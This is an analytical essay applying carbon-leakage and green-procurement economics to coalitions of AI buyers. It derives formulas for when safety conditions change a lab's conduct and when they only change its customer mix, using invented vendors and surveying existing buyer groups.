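# Demand leakage from AI buyer coalitions: when safety conditions change a lab's conduct and when they only change its customers

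## What leakage means when buyers set safety conditions

Demand leakage is the movement of sales from customers who set conditions on a product to customers who set none. The term adapts carbon leakage, an idea from climate economics. It matters for AI safety because large customers might push AI companies to be more careful by refusing to buy from careless ones. These companies, usually called labs, develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and sell access to it. Suppose a group of banks, hospitals and city governments agrees to buy only from labs that meet certain safety conditions. A lab that finds the conditions costly can either accept them or sell to customers who set none.

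A coalition is a group of customers who buy frontier AI only from vendors that meet agreed safety conditions. A vendor is a lab that develops frontier models and sells access to them, and an outsider is any buyer who does not set the coalition's conditions. Conduct means how a lab trains, tests, secures and releases its models, whoever the customer is. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both labs pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Such a pause is a change of conduct. A lab that loses a hospital chain and signs up a defence agency has changed only its sales mix, meaning which customers it sells to and in what proportions.

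### Carbon leakage

Cameron and Baudry (2022), in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, define carbon leakage as a displacement of emissions from a region with stringent climate policies towards a region with less stringent ones. The leakage rate puts a number on it:

$$L = \frac{\text{rise in emissions outside the regulated area}}{\text{fall in emissions inside it}}$$

Both quantities are changes that the policy causes. If a carbon tax cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and raises them abroad by 25 tonnes, the leakage rate is 25% and world emissions fall by 75 tonnes. IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, a toolkit from a sustainable-development think tank, cites average estimates of 25% from the International Monetary Fund and 13% from the OECD. World emissions still fall slightly at a leakage rate of 95%, though the policy would be hard to defend politically, and they rise if the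 rate exceeds 100%.

Leakage has two main channels. In the first, the tax raises costs at home, so production moves to factories abroad. In the second, the regulated area burns less oil, gas and coal, which lowers the world price, so people elsewhere burn more. Cameron and Baudry add an innovation channel that works in the opposite direction. Regulated firms invent cleaner methods, which spread to unregulated places and reduce emissions there too, so leakage can be negative.

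Another mechanism, which trade researchers call reshuffling, matters a great deal for AI. Some governments charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. A foreign steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can respond by sending the clean steel to the country with the charge and the dirty steel everywhere else. The importing country's figures improve, but IISD points out that the emissions intensity of foreign production has not changed.

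### From emissions to AI purchases

When a coalition stops buying from a lab, the lab loses its spending but still owns or rents the data-centre chips that processed its members' queries. The lab can cut its price or loosen its usage limits until other customers take up that spare capacity. Spare capacity is therefore the nearest counterpart to cheap fuel.

Four kinds of outsider could buy what the coalition doesn't: defence agencies, foreign buyers, consumers, and businesses that set no conditions. They differ greatly in size and in what they will pay. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), but the number of users is a poor guide to how much revenue consumers could replace.

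The production channel also applies to AI. A lab that accepts the coalition's conditions may release models later and pay for outside tests, and customers who value neither may move to a rival that refused. Labs can also exchange customers without any change in costs. If the coalition moves its business to a careful lab that is short of chips, that lab may have to turn away some other customers, who can then go to the lab the coalition left. Each lab then does about as much business as before, but with different customers. The innovation channel is more hopeful, because a testing method or security tool that one lab builds to satisfy the coalition may spread to labs that never dealt with the coalition.

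The leakage rate for AI purchases follows the same pattern:

$$L = \frac{\text{extra quantity that outsiders buy because the coalition withdrew}}{\text{quantity that the coalition withdrew}}$$

Quantity could mean hours of computing or tokens (the fragments of text by which labs meter use). If the coalition withdraws 100 units and outsiders buy 40 more than they otherwise would have, leakage is 40%. In practice, it is hard to tell how much outsiders would have bought otherwise. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, an issue brief from the environmental-economics institute Resources for the Future, notes that production can shift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in other regions. The AI market is growing fast, so a lab that lost a coalition in January and had more outside customers by December might have gained all the new ones anyway.

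### Where the analogy breaks

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever someone emits it, so a climate economist can judge most of a policy's net effect from its leakage rate. The harm from a unit of AI service is not uniform in this way. Resources for the Future makes a related point about carbon: a shift in production is not always a shift in emissions, because the result depends on how clean each producer is. AI sales can likewise leak without any risk leaking with them, or risk can leak without sales.

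A rough way to write the risk from one lab is

$$R = D(c) + \sum_i q_i h_i$$

where $c$ is the lab's conduct, $D(c)$ is the risk that comes from developing models at all, $q_i$ is the quantity that customer group $i$ buys, and $h_i$ is the average harm from one unit of that group's use. $D$ would include, for instance, a model that breaks out of its test environment, or thieves who copy it before release. (Conduct affects $h_i$ as well, since a carefully tested model is probably harder to misuse, but the simpler form is enough here.) For carbon, $D$ is zero and every $h_i$ is the same, so only total quantity counts.

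In an invented example, a lab has a development risk of 80 and sells 20 units of service, each with a harm of 1, for a total of 100. The coalition, which buys 5 of those units, withdraws.

- If nobody takes up the 5 units, the total falls to 95.
- If outsiders take up all 5 and use them much as the coalition did, the total stays at 100.
- If those outsiders put them to uses twice as harmful, it rises to 105.
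- If the lab had instead changed its conduct and halved its development risk, the total would have been 60, with every customer still in place.

On these numbers, a coalition's withdrawal reduces risk only a little even with zero leakage, while a change in the lab's conduct reduces it a lot. But that result depends mostly on the 80–20 split. If development risk were 20 and use risk 80, with the coalition still buying a quarter, a withdrawal that nobody replaced would cut the total from 100 to 80, while halving development risk would cut it only to 90. So the disagreement about where the danger lies has to be addressed before any argument over leakage. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes safety advocates as assuming that critical risks emerge from the development of AI systems. Someone who shares that assumption should judge a coalition mainly by its effect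 on the lab's conduct, while someone who expects most of the harm to come from customers' misuse should pay more attention to who the lab's customers are, and will find the carbon analogy a closer fit.

Lost revenue complicates the formula, because a lab that cannot replace it has less to spend on its next model. That might slow development and so lower $D$ without changing how carefully the lab works. The lab might also cut its safety staff before making other cuts. It could use at least some of the freed chips to train or test new models instead of serving other customers, whereas a power station that loses its customers has no similar use for its coal.

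The analogy is also too pessimistic in one respect. A climate policy with 25% leakage delivers three quarters of its intended cut, whatever the policy's size. A lab's conduct tends to change in larger steps, such as starting to send new models to outside testers before release. This is a matter of degree, since testing can be more or less thorough, but a coalition slightly too small to move the lab may achieve almost nothing, while a slightly larger one gets the safer practice for everyone, including outsiders.

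### Three outcomes for one lab

Imagine a lab called Alder with $1 billion in annual revenue, $200 million of it from a coalition of banks and hospitals. The coalition asks Alder to have outside testers examine every new model before release and to run its most dangerous experiments only in sealed computing environments.

Alder may change its conduct by hiring the testers and building the sealed environments, and so keep the 200 million. A defence agency that never asked for these measures then buys tested models too, because Alder no longer releases any other kind.

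Or Alder may make a compliant version for the coalition. It takes an older model that outside testers have already examined, runs it on separate servers with detailed logs, and sells it to the banks and hospitals. It releases its newest model to everyone else untested and continues the dangerous experiments. This is the same reshuffling as the steelmaker's. The coalition gains a better-checked system for its patients and account holders, but $D$ does not change.

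How easily Alder can do this depends on how the coalition words its demands. The lab can meet a product-level condition, such as a test report on the model that the hospital uses, by changing only the coalition's version of the service. A firm-wide condition, such as the sealed environments, applies to the lab's conduct as a whole, so the older model on its separate servers would not satisfy it. This distinction might matter less if labs find it impractical to build separate products. Leicht discusses this problem for governments outside the United States and China. Their rules formally cover only entry to their own markets, but he mentions the pull of those markets and the infeasibility of developing wholly separate AI products for them. If the same holds for private buyers, some product-level conditions would also affect how labs develop their models. However, Alder did not need a wholly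 separate product, only an older model and some different servers. Leicht himself considers it unrealistic for safety advocates in such countries to pursue leverage.

Alder may instead replace the coalition. It refuses the conditions, loses the 200 million, and sells the freed capacity at a discount to a foreign telecoms company and a defence ministry for 150 million. Alder is now 5% smaller but works as it did before. The risk could even rise if the new customers put the models to more dangerous uses or ask Alder to remove safeguards the hospitals were content with.

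A lab that has changed its conduct and a lab that has only made a compliant version can look identical to the coalition, because everything its members buy meets their conditions either way. Telling them apart requires knowing what the lab does for customers who did not set conditions. Real cases would probably be mixed. For example, Alder could accept the outside tests for all its models, offer the logs only to the coalition, and refuse the sealed environments outright.

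### Whether such a coalition exists

As of December 2026, ten English-language searches of the web and the news found no group of buyers that makes its purchases of frontier AI depend on a lab's conduct. This does not prove that none exists, because the searches did not cover academic papers and companies might keep such an agreement private. Several groups come close in some respects.

The closest example on the buyers' side is PACT AI, the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI, which began in the summer of 2026. Its members include companies that use AI, technical experts, insurers and civil society groups. The National Retail Federation's *NRF Joins PACT AI as Founding Member* (2026) lists its three areas of work as policy, professionalising AI assurance (independent checking of AI systems), and growing a market for it. Denver Health (2026), a hospital system that also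 joined as a founding member, hopes for shared ways to evaluate whether AI performs as intended in real settings. Neither announcement mentions any condition on what members may buy. PACT AI could still matter to a later coalition, which would need credible testers to check that its conditions were met.

Public agencies have gone further towards buying on common terms. City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* recounts that vendors were hesitant to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, and that staff in other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition, and *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) puts its reach at more than 900. The coalition's documents include standard contract clauses and an AI FactSheet, which the vendor fills in during procurement. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes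 the FactSheet as a record of technical details about a given AI system. Because it covers only that system, a lab could complete it truthfully without changing how it trains the next one.

Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an opinion article, urges the largest buyers to write common minimum requirements into their next contracts, within the limits antitrust law sets on agreements between competitors. This call suggests that its author did not know of an existing coalition. Vendors would supply results from outside tests that fit the buyer's planned use, open their records after something goes wrong, and fix any agreed safeguard that fails. These terms mostly concern the service the customer receives. The scientists' open letter that prompted the article went further, asking organisations that develop and test AI systems capable of cyberattacks,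 as well as those that deploy them, to adopt "high-assurance containment systems". A buyers' agreement could make this a firm-wide condition, but the article does not propose it as a contract term.

Two other efforts are structured differently. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning a body modelled on the regulator of American brokers. It might well affect conduct, but the sellers would set the terms. In QuitGPT, a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, customers do withdraw. Its organisers claimed in March 2026 that more than 2.5 million people had taken part, but KTVU explained that this figure combines cancelled subscriptions, pledges and social media posts. The boycott grew after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, so much of the anger was about whom OpenAI sells to.

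There is no coalition to observe yet, so nobody can measure how a frontier lab responds to one. The available evidence consists of theoretical models of prices and of a vendor's incentives, analogies with carbon policy and with commodity buyers who set conditions together, and partial indications from the labs' accounts, their products and their disputes with individual customers.

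## Price theory: how much of a withdrawn purchase other buyers take up

When labs cut prices to fill the capacity that a coalition leaves idle, outsiders buy more, but some of that capacity is no longer worth running at the lower price. The leakage rate depends on how much of the withdrawn quantity outsiders buy and how much labs stop supplying.

### Deriving the leakage rate

Suppose all customers buy the same AI service at one price. The coalition buys a share $s$ of the total quantity sold, $Q$, and outsiders buy the remaining $(1-s)Q$. When the price falls by 1%, outsiders buy $\varepsilon$ per cent more and sellers offer $\eta$ per cent less, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of outsiders' demand, written here as a positive number, and $\eta$ is the elasticity of supply. In the short run $\eta$ is probably small for AI, because a lab pays for its data centres whether or not anybody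 uses them.

Now the coalition cuts its purchases by a small fraction $w$ of the whole market, and the price falls by a fraction $p$. Outsiders buy $\varepsilon p(1-s)Q$ more and sellers supply $\eta pQ$ less. The price stops falling when these two changes together equal the quantity that the coalition withdrew:

$$wQ = \varepsilon p(1-s)Q + \eta pQ \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{w}{\eta+\varepsilon(1-s)}$$

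The leakage rate is therefore:

$$L = \frac{\varepsilon p(1-s)}{w} = \frac{\varepsilon(1-s)}{\eta+\varepsilon(1-s)}$$

For example, take a market of 1,000 units at $1 each, of which the coalition buys 200. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 and $\eta$ be 0.2. If the coalition buys 10 fewer units, which is 1% of the market, the price falls by 1%. Outsiders buy 8 more units and sellers supply 2 fewer, so leakage is 80%.

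Leakage falls as the coalition grows, since fewer outsiders remain to respond to the lower price, but the effect is weak. With the same elasticities, $L$ is 83% for a coalition with 5% of the market and 71% for one with half of it. The supply elasticity $\eta$ matters more. If it were 1 instead of 0.2, leakage for the coalition with a fifth of the market would be 44%, because sellers would shut down capacity rather than sell it cheaply.

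### Why lost revenue can exceed lost sales

A lab deciding whether to accept the coalition's conditions cares about revenue, which can fall even when outsiders take up most of the withdrawn units. In the example, sellers took in $1,000 before the coalition cut its purchases and about $988 afterwards, from 998 units at 99 cents each. The coalition withdrew only $10 of spending, but sellers lost about $12 because the discount on the 990 units people were still buying cost them $9.90, while outsiders' 8 extra units brought in $7.92.

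In general, the price falls by $p$ and the quantity by $\eta p$, so revenue falls by roughly $(1+\eta)p$. Comparing that fall with the revenue the coalition withdrew gives the replacement rate, to a first approximation:

$$r = 1-\frac{(1+\eta)p}{w} = 1-\frac{1+\eta}{\eta+\varepsilon(1-s)}$$

In the example, $r$ is −20%. It is negative because every customer gets the discount, including the coalition on the 190 units it still buys.

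That last detail means the formula suits a small first withdrawal. If the coalition leaves entirely, it has no remaining purchases to discount. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, outsiders then buy more, but each unit costs proportionately less, so they spend exactly what they spent before and $r$ is zero. The table covers small and full withdrawals by a coalition with 20% of the market. The figures for a full withdrawal assume that the elasticities stay constant however far the price falls.

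| Case | $L$, small first withdrawal | $r$, small first withdrawal | $L$, full withdrawal | $r$, full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=1$, $\eta=1$ | 44% | −11% | 47% | 0% |
| $\varepsilon=1$, $\eta=0.2$ | 80% | −20% | 82% | 0% |
| $\varepsilon=3$, $\eta=0.2$ | 92% | 54% | 93% | 60% |
| Fixed price, with a long enough queue | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So a coalition can fail to reduce the use of AI and still hurt the vendors badly. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 and $\eta$ at 0.2, after a full withdrawal the vendors still serve 96% of their former output but earn only 80% of their former revenue. They save little on costs, since nearly all the chips are still running.

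The outcome therefore depends largely on whether outsiders' demand elasticity is much above 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies businesses that pay for language models by usage, with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models. Its preliminary estimates of short-run elasticity are just above one. If a coalition with a fifth of the market left altogether, and $\varepsilon$ were 1.1 and $\eta$ 0.2, vendors would recover about 7% of the revenue the coalition had provided. That is encouraging for a coalition, but the estimate comes from business users and may not apply to a defence ministry or to consumers on monthly subscriptions. It is also a short-run figure. Given a few years of cheaper AI, businesses could find many new uses for it, and the case with $\varepsilon$ at 3 might then be closer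 to the truth.

### When customers are already queuing

Other buyers can take up the whole withdrawn purchase without a fall in price. A lab with more demand than it can serve at its list price may ration service through waiting lists or usage limits. When the coalition leaves, customers who wanted more service buy the freed capacity at the same price. Leakage and replacement are then both 100%, and the withdrawal puts no financial pressure on the lab.

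Waiting customers replace withdrawn purchases at full price only until the queue runs out. Suppose labs can serve 1,000 units at $1 each and customers want 1,150, which leaves a queue of 150. If the coalition withdraws its 200, waiting customers take 150 units at full price, and the labs have to discount to sell the other 50.

Scarce chips alone do not protect a vendor in this way. Suppose labs have a fixed number of chips ($\eta$ is zero) but no queue, because the price is already high enough to balance supply and demand. If the coalition leaves and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the labs have to cut the price by 20% to sell all 1,000 units to outsiders, who still pay $800 in total. Leakage is again 100%, but the vendors have replaced none of the coalition's money. Judging a coalition's leverage therefore requires knowing how much demand is waiting at the current price, which is harder to observe than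 whether the data centres are full. As labs add chips, a coalition that has no leverage during a shortage could regain it a year or two later, and a lab that expects this might be reluctant to lose a large, steady customer even while others are queuing.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

The formulas assume that all buyers pay the same price, that sellers take that price as given, and that changes are small enough for elasticities to describe. None of these assumptions fits AI very well, and the resulting errors do not all bias the estimate in the same direction.

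The assumption of a single price overstates the coalition's effect more than any other assumption here. Demirer and colleagues found persistent price differences among models of similar ability, with open-source models (which anyone can download and run) 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. A single lab can also charge different customers different prices. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes menus of token budgets, where users reveal how much they need by picking the plan that fits their expected use. A lab that can tell new customers from old ones can discount only the spare capacity. In the 1,000-unit example, discounting only the 8 extra units to 99 cents would recover $7.92 of the lost $10, so $r$ would be 79% instead of −20%. The better labs are at charging different prices, the closer the replacement rate comes to the leakage rate. Existing customers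 might hear of the discount and demand it too, but probably not until their contracts are up for renewal.

The assumption that sellers take the price as given is doubtful because there are few frontier labs and their models differ. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that some new models mostly attract new users while others mostly take users from competing models, and concluded that providers could keep some pricing power. A lab with such power and plenty of spare chips may already charge buyers outside the coalition the price that earns it most. If the coalition's members were about as price-sensitive as everybody else, losing them would give the lab no reason to change that price. Very little demand would leak, and the lab would replace little of the lost revenue. This argument fails when chips are scarce, because the lab was keeping its price high partly to limit demand.

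A coalition with a fifth of the market would cause a large shock by withdrawing, and elasticities measured on ordinary price movements may not hold for a shock of that size. Its effect would also be hard to separate from the rapid fall in AI prices. In a later version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability fell roughly a thousandfold. A coalition that lowered prices by another few per cent would have trouble detecting the difference.

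Most importantly, the formulas assume that the coalition goes without the AI it stops buying. Banks and hospitals that depend on frontier AI would more likely buy it from a lab that meets their conditions. Total demand then stays the same, and the price may not move.

### Reshuffling

Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram (2008), in *Local Solutions to Global Problems*, worked out when a rule on buyers fails for this reason. In their example, California accounts for 10% of the world market for sea bass and allows only sustainably caught fish to be sold in the state. If more than 10% of the world's sea bass is already sustainably caught, traders can meet the rule by sending that fish to California, and nobody has to fish differently. A consumer boycott fails in the same way when enough other customers do not care about its cause.

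Reshuffling is complete only if buyers outside the state don't care which of the two kinds of fish they buy and matching buyers with new sellers costs nothing. California's electricity market came close to meeting these conditions. A state law restricted utilities' new long-term purchases to plants no dirtier than a modern gas plant. Bushnell and colleagues found that plenty of plants outside California already qualified, so the utilities could buy from those and leave the dirtier power to other states. Rules requiring a minimum share of renewable power were harder to evade. Many states set the share at 15% or more when only California and Maine generated over 10% of their power from renewables, so meeting the rules required new capacity.

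For AI, let $g$ be the share of the market's output that already meets the coalition's conditions. If $g$ is at least as large as the coalition's share $s$, the coalition can get everything it needs by swapping suppliers with other customers, and no lab has to change its conduct. If $g$ is 15% and the coalition buys 20%, swapping covers three quarters of its purchases. For the remaining 5% of the market, either a lab starts to comply or the coalition goes without. If it goes without and leakage on that part is 80%, outsiders take up four of the five percentage points, and the coalition reduces the total use of AI by 1%.

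The size of $g$ depends on what the coalition asks for. Under a product-level condition, Alder, the imaginary lab with an older, tested model, could raise $g$ quickly by offering that model. Under a firm-wide condition, a lab's output counts toward $g$ only if the whole lab complies. If only one small lab complies, $g$ cannot exceed that lab's share of the market. If none does, $g$ is zero and there is nothing to reshuffle, but the coalition must then persuade at least one lab to change or do without frontier AI.

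Reshuffling is also likely to be less complete in AI than in fish. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model is best for every use, so some of the careful lab's existing customers will prefer its models and stay unless its price goes up. The careful lab therefore earns something from the coalition's arrival even when total demand is unchanged, which gives other labs a modest reason to become careful too.

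### Crowding out and economies of scale

Once the coalition needs more compliant service than it can get by trading places with other buyers, the result depends on how the cost of supplying that service changes as output grows. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, analysed this for governments that choose environmentally better products. If each additional unit costs more to make than the last, government purchases push up the price of the green product and private buyers switch away from it, which economists call crowding out.

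The leakage formula also shows how much the coalition's added purchases from compliant labs displace those of other customers. In a market for compliant AI of 1,000 units, the coalition again buys 200, and the elasticities are still 1 for demand and 0.2 for supply. If the coalition orders 10 more units, the price rises by 1%, other customers buy 8 fewer, and sellers supply only 2 more. Those other customers may well go to the labs the coalition left. This example fits the short run in AI, when a careful lab cannot quickly get more chips and qualified outside testers may be scarce.

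Marron's other, more hopeful result is that private buyers may follow the government instead of offsetting it if production has large economies of scale. Many safety measures have this cost structure. Suppose sealed computing environments and a testing programme cost a lab $100 million a year, however many customers it has. If only the coalition buys from that lab, and it buys 100 million units a year, the measures add $1 to the cost of each unit. If outsiders buy another 400 million, the added cost falls to 20 cents. Outsiders who would never pay an extra dollar for safety might not notice 20 cents. Training costs work similarly, because a lab can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers. A lab that loses the coalition has fewer sales to pay for its next model. If its models fell behind over several years, it could lose outsiders as well, which would make leakage from that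 lab negative.

However, economies of scale help whichever lab has the most customers. If the coalition buys 20% of the market and nearly all outsiders stay with labs that refused, those labs can spread their costs over more customers, and their advantage may grow. Bushnell and colleagues describe how scale can instead favour the coalition. When the regulated market is large enough, making everything to its standard becomes cheaper than making two kinds of product, so the stricter rule reaches buyers it never covered. California's limits on vehicle pollution often led in time to equally strict national rules. Whether a coalition can achieve this depends on whether each vendor decides to comply, which cannot be determined from market-wide elasticities.

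Marron also warns that green purchasing can raise total production, which can sometimes increase environmental damage even as the green share grows. The same problem arises with AI if part of the danger comes from use. If a coalition pays a careful lab to expand and the labs it left cut their prices, AI service could become safer per unit on average while total use rises.

### Whether any supplier has to change

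Marron treats the government as a customer choosing between existing products. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2016), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, also consider how suppliers respond. In their model, a polluting firm can invest in cleaner technology, or decline to bid and keep selling to others. They conclude that green purchasing has limited potential and can even be counterproductive.

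Lundberg and Marklund (2016), in *Influence of Green Public Procurement on Bids and Prices*, give three conditions for a purchasing rule to change production. The standard must go beyond what suppliers already do, at least one supplier that falls short must find it worthwhile to invest, and the buyer must be willing to pay extra. In their example with four suppliers, two already meet a mild standard, so the buyer can purchase from them without any supplier changing. None meets a stricter standard, so that rule works only if at least one supplier invests. Some may drop out instead, which reduces competition and lets the remaining bidders charge more than the improvement costs.

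This suggests a simple test of whether a coalition has any effect. If its members pay no more than other customers, their suppliers probably met the conditions already. Lundberg and Marklund applied the test to contracts for cleaning Swedish public buildings between 2008 and 2010. Of six categories of environmental requirement, only those on chemicals raised the winning price. Requirements on vehicles raised the average bid but not the winning price. Cleaning firms seem to have already met most of the requirements.

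In American federal purchasing, by contrast, green requirements come with a large premium. *It's not easy being green* (Brogaard, Gerasimova and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly six million contracts from 2007 to 2024 and found that green ones cost 18 to 43% more on average than similar contracts without green requirements. But a high price does not prove that suppliers changed. The paper also found more delays and contract modifications, and a larger premium where the regulations were complicated, so some of the money may have paid for administration. Crowding out also raises the price. An AI buyer coalition therefore has reason to suspect reshuffling if it pays no premium, but it cannot assume that a 30% premium has bought better conduct.

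Danilina and Trionfetti's *Carrot and Stick* models many competing firms that can pay a fixed cost to adopt a green technology, with the government as the only customer that cares whether they do. The most productive firms adopt it and the others carry on as before. When the country opens to trade, competition among the green firms becomes tougher and the non-green part of the market grows. The AI counterpart would be the strongest labs complying while weaker and foreign labs specialise in customers without conditions. The comparison is loose, because firms can enter and leave the market in this model much more easily than anyone can start a frontier lab.

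At least one study has tested Marron's prediction of crowding out directly, and the prediction did not hold. Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024), in *The greener, the better?*, followed publicly traded American companies from 2007 to 2019, before and after they won their first contract under a federal programme that spends about $88 billion a year on products that can contain recycled material. The winners' sales to private customers grew rather than shrank. Their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5%, which would not have happened if they had merely sold their existing green products to the government and the rest elsewhere. They also spent more on research. However, the researchers could not detect a fall in total emissions, possibly because the winners expanded. The study compares companies, so it cannot show whether buyers elsewhere in the market took up what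 the government no longer bought.

The programme's design may explain some of its success. Agencies have to buy the product with the highest recycled content practicable, so a supplier that already does well can still lose sales to one that does better. A fixed standard gives suppliers that already meet it no such incentive to improve. A coalition of AI buyers could likewise favour the lab with the strongest safety practices, even if several labs pass a minimum test, but it would need a credible way to rank them.

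## A vendor's choice: the share of demand at which complying pays

A lab deciding whether to accept a coalition's conditions can compare two losses. If it refuses, it loses the profit on the coalition's business, less whatever it earns by selling to customers outside the coalition instead. If it complies, it pays for the safety measures and may lose outside customers who dislike slower releases or stricter limits on use.

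### Deriving the threshold

Let $R$ now stand for the vendor's yearly revenue and $s$ for the coalition's share of it. The contribution margin $m$ is the part of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving that customer, and the replacement rate $r$ is, as before, the part of the lost revenue that outsiders make up. A vendor that refuses loses $ms(1-r)R$ a year. A vendor that complies pays $C$ a year for firm-wide measures and loses a further $mgR$, where $g$ is now the share of revenue that comes from buyers who leave because it complies. Complying pays when

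$$ms(1-r)R > C + mgR$$

Dividing both sides by $m(1-r)R$ gives the threshold share:

$$s^* = \frac{C/(mR)+g}{1-r}$$

Birch, an invented vendor, has revenue of $60 billion and a contribution margin of 50%. Firm-wide compliance costs it $3 billion a year and drives away buyers worth 1% of revenue, for a total cost of $3.3 billion. If Birch could replace none of the coalition's spending, the threshold would be 11% of revenue, or $6.6 billion, because losing that revenue would also cost it $3.3 billion in profit. At a replacement rate of 0.5 the threshold is 22%, and at 0.8 it is 55%. At 0.9 it is 110%, so no coalition is large enough to make complying pay.

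A small error in estimating the replacement rate $r$ can therefore ruin a coalition's plans, because the threshold rises from 37% to 55% as $r$ goes from 0.7 to 0.8. Halving the cost of the conditions, $C$, would lower the threshold from 55% to 30% when $r$ is 0.8.

These figures are too high for some labs because the formula assumes that serving costs fall with every dollar of revenue the lab fails to replace. If Birch resells all the computing time that the coalition gave up, but at a lower price, its costs do not fall. Each unreplaced dollar then reduces profit by a full dollar, and the threshold becomes $(C/R+mg)/(1-r)$. With a 50% margin, that is half the earlier figure.

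| Replacement rate | Threshold if costs fall in step with revenue | Threshold if costs do not fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 110% (no coalition suffices) | 55% |

The right-hand column also fits a lab that leaves the chips idle but has to keep paying for them. Over several years, as its chip contracts expire, the lab can shrink to match its sales, and the left-hand column then fits better.

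A queue of waiting customers makes $r$ depend on the coalition's size. Suppose waiting customers would replace up to 15% of Birch's revenue at full price, and nobody would replace any more. The first 15 points of a coalition's share then put no pressure on Birch. Birch complies once the unreplaced part reaches 11%, so the threshold is 26%.

The same conditions burden a small lab more. If a vendor with revenue of $20 billion also had to pay $3 billion a year, its threshold at a replacement rate of zero would be 31% instead of 11%. To the extent that $C$ is a fixed cost, a coalition gains leverage over a lab as the lab grows, provided that the coalition's spending keeps pace. $C$ includes only the cost of what the lab would not have done anyway, minus any savings, such as those from fewer accidents. $C$ might be close to zero for a lab that was about to build sealed computing environments for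 its own reasons.

### Delayed releases and doubts about the coalition

Some conditions cost little in wages and equipment but delay new models. Suppose outside testing delays each of Birch's two major releases a year by one month, and each new model brings in an extra $500 million a month. The delays cost Birch $1 billion in revenue and $500 million in profit, so $C$ rises from $3 billion to $3.5 billion. At a replacement rate of 0.5, the threshold rises from 22% to 25%. Three-month delays would raise it to 32%.

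Customers who leave for good during the wait, because a rival already sells something better, count towards $g$. If three-month delays drove away 5% of revenue instead of 1%, the threshold would reach 40%. This part of the cost would be smaller if every serious rival had to wait for the same tests, because few customers would gain anything by leaving.

A lab also has to guess whether the coalition will last. *Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025) models companies that can make a one-time, irreversible investment to switch from a polluting technology to a clean one, while investors' taste for clean companies varies randomly. Uncertainty about that taste makes the companies delay the switch.

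The same reasoning applies to a lab that has to build something before it can comply. Suppose the sealed environments cost a one-time $7 billion, and keeping the coalition is worth $3 billion a year for four years, with an even chance that the coalition dissolves after the first. If Birch builds at once, it gains $3 billion in the first year and an average of $4.5 billion over the next three, which leaves $0.5 billion after the cost of building. If it waits a year and builds only if the coalition survives, it has an even chance of gaining $9 billion − $7 billion, which averages $1 billion. So Birch waits, even though building at once would also be profitable. The coalition could prevent this by signing contracts for several years, or by committing its business to a rival so that a lab that waits cannot win it back.

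Sunk costs help the coalition once a vendor has started complying. If compliance costs Birch only $1 billion a year after the facilities are built, its threshold for continuing to comply is 9% at a replacement rate of 0.5, compared with 22% for starting. A coalition that has lost members might therefore be able to keep a vendor complying even if it could no longer get the vendor to start.

### The option of a separate service

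Besides complying or refusing, Birch can offer the coalition a separate compliant service, as Alder did with its older, tested model, and carry on as before with everyone else. Suppose this costs Birch $0.4 billion a year, plus five cents for every dollar the coalition spends, and drives away no customers outside the coalition.

If the coalition provides 25% of Birch's revenue and $r$ is 0.5, the yearly costs are:

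- $3.75 billion if Birch refuses.
- $3.3 billion if it complies as a whole firm.
- $1.15 billion if it offers the separate service and the coalition accepts.

This coalition is above the 22% threshold and could have changed Birch's conduct, but because it accepts the separate service, it changes only the sales mix, as Alder's customers did. A larger coalition would do hardly any better, because on these numbers the separate service is cheaper than firm-wide compliance until the coalition provides 97% of revenue.

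If a separate service costs twenty cents per dollar to run instead of five, firm-wide compliance becomes the cheaper choice once the coalition provides about 24% of revenue. A coalition can raise that cost by insisting that its version be as capable as the newest model on sale. Birch then cannot supply last year's model and has to put each new model through the tests while it is still new. Birch could still develop the model carelessly, though, because the tests only cover the finished model.

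Rejecting the separate service is risky because a coalition that turns out to be below the threshold loses its vendor without changing its conduct, when it could have had a safer product. The offer can also divide the members. A hospital gets the whole benefit of a tested model for its own patients, but it shares the benefit of better conduct with everyone, including outsiders who contributed nothing. If members worth four percentage points of revenue accepted Birch's offer on their own, the remaining 21% would fall short of the threshold.

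### Competition between vendors

The formula so far leaves out the business a complying vendor may win from its rivals. In this example, Birch has one rival, Cedar, with the same size and costs. The coalition spends $24 billion a year, half with each vendor, which is 20% of each one's revenue. Each vendor can replace 80% of any coalition revenue it loses, and a vendor that complies alone has enough spare chips to serve the whole coalition. The table gives the change in yearly profit in billions of dollars, with Birch's figure first.

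| | Cedar complies | Cedar refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Birch complies | −3.0, −3.0 | +2.7, −0.9 |
| Birch refuses | −0.9, +2.7 | −1.2, −1.2 |

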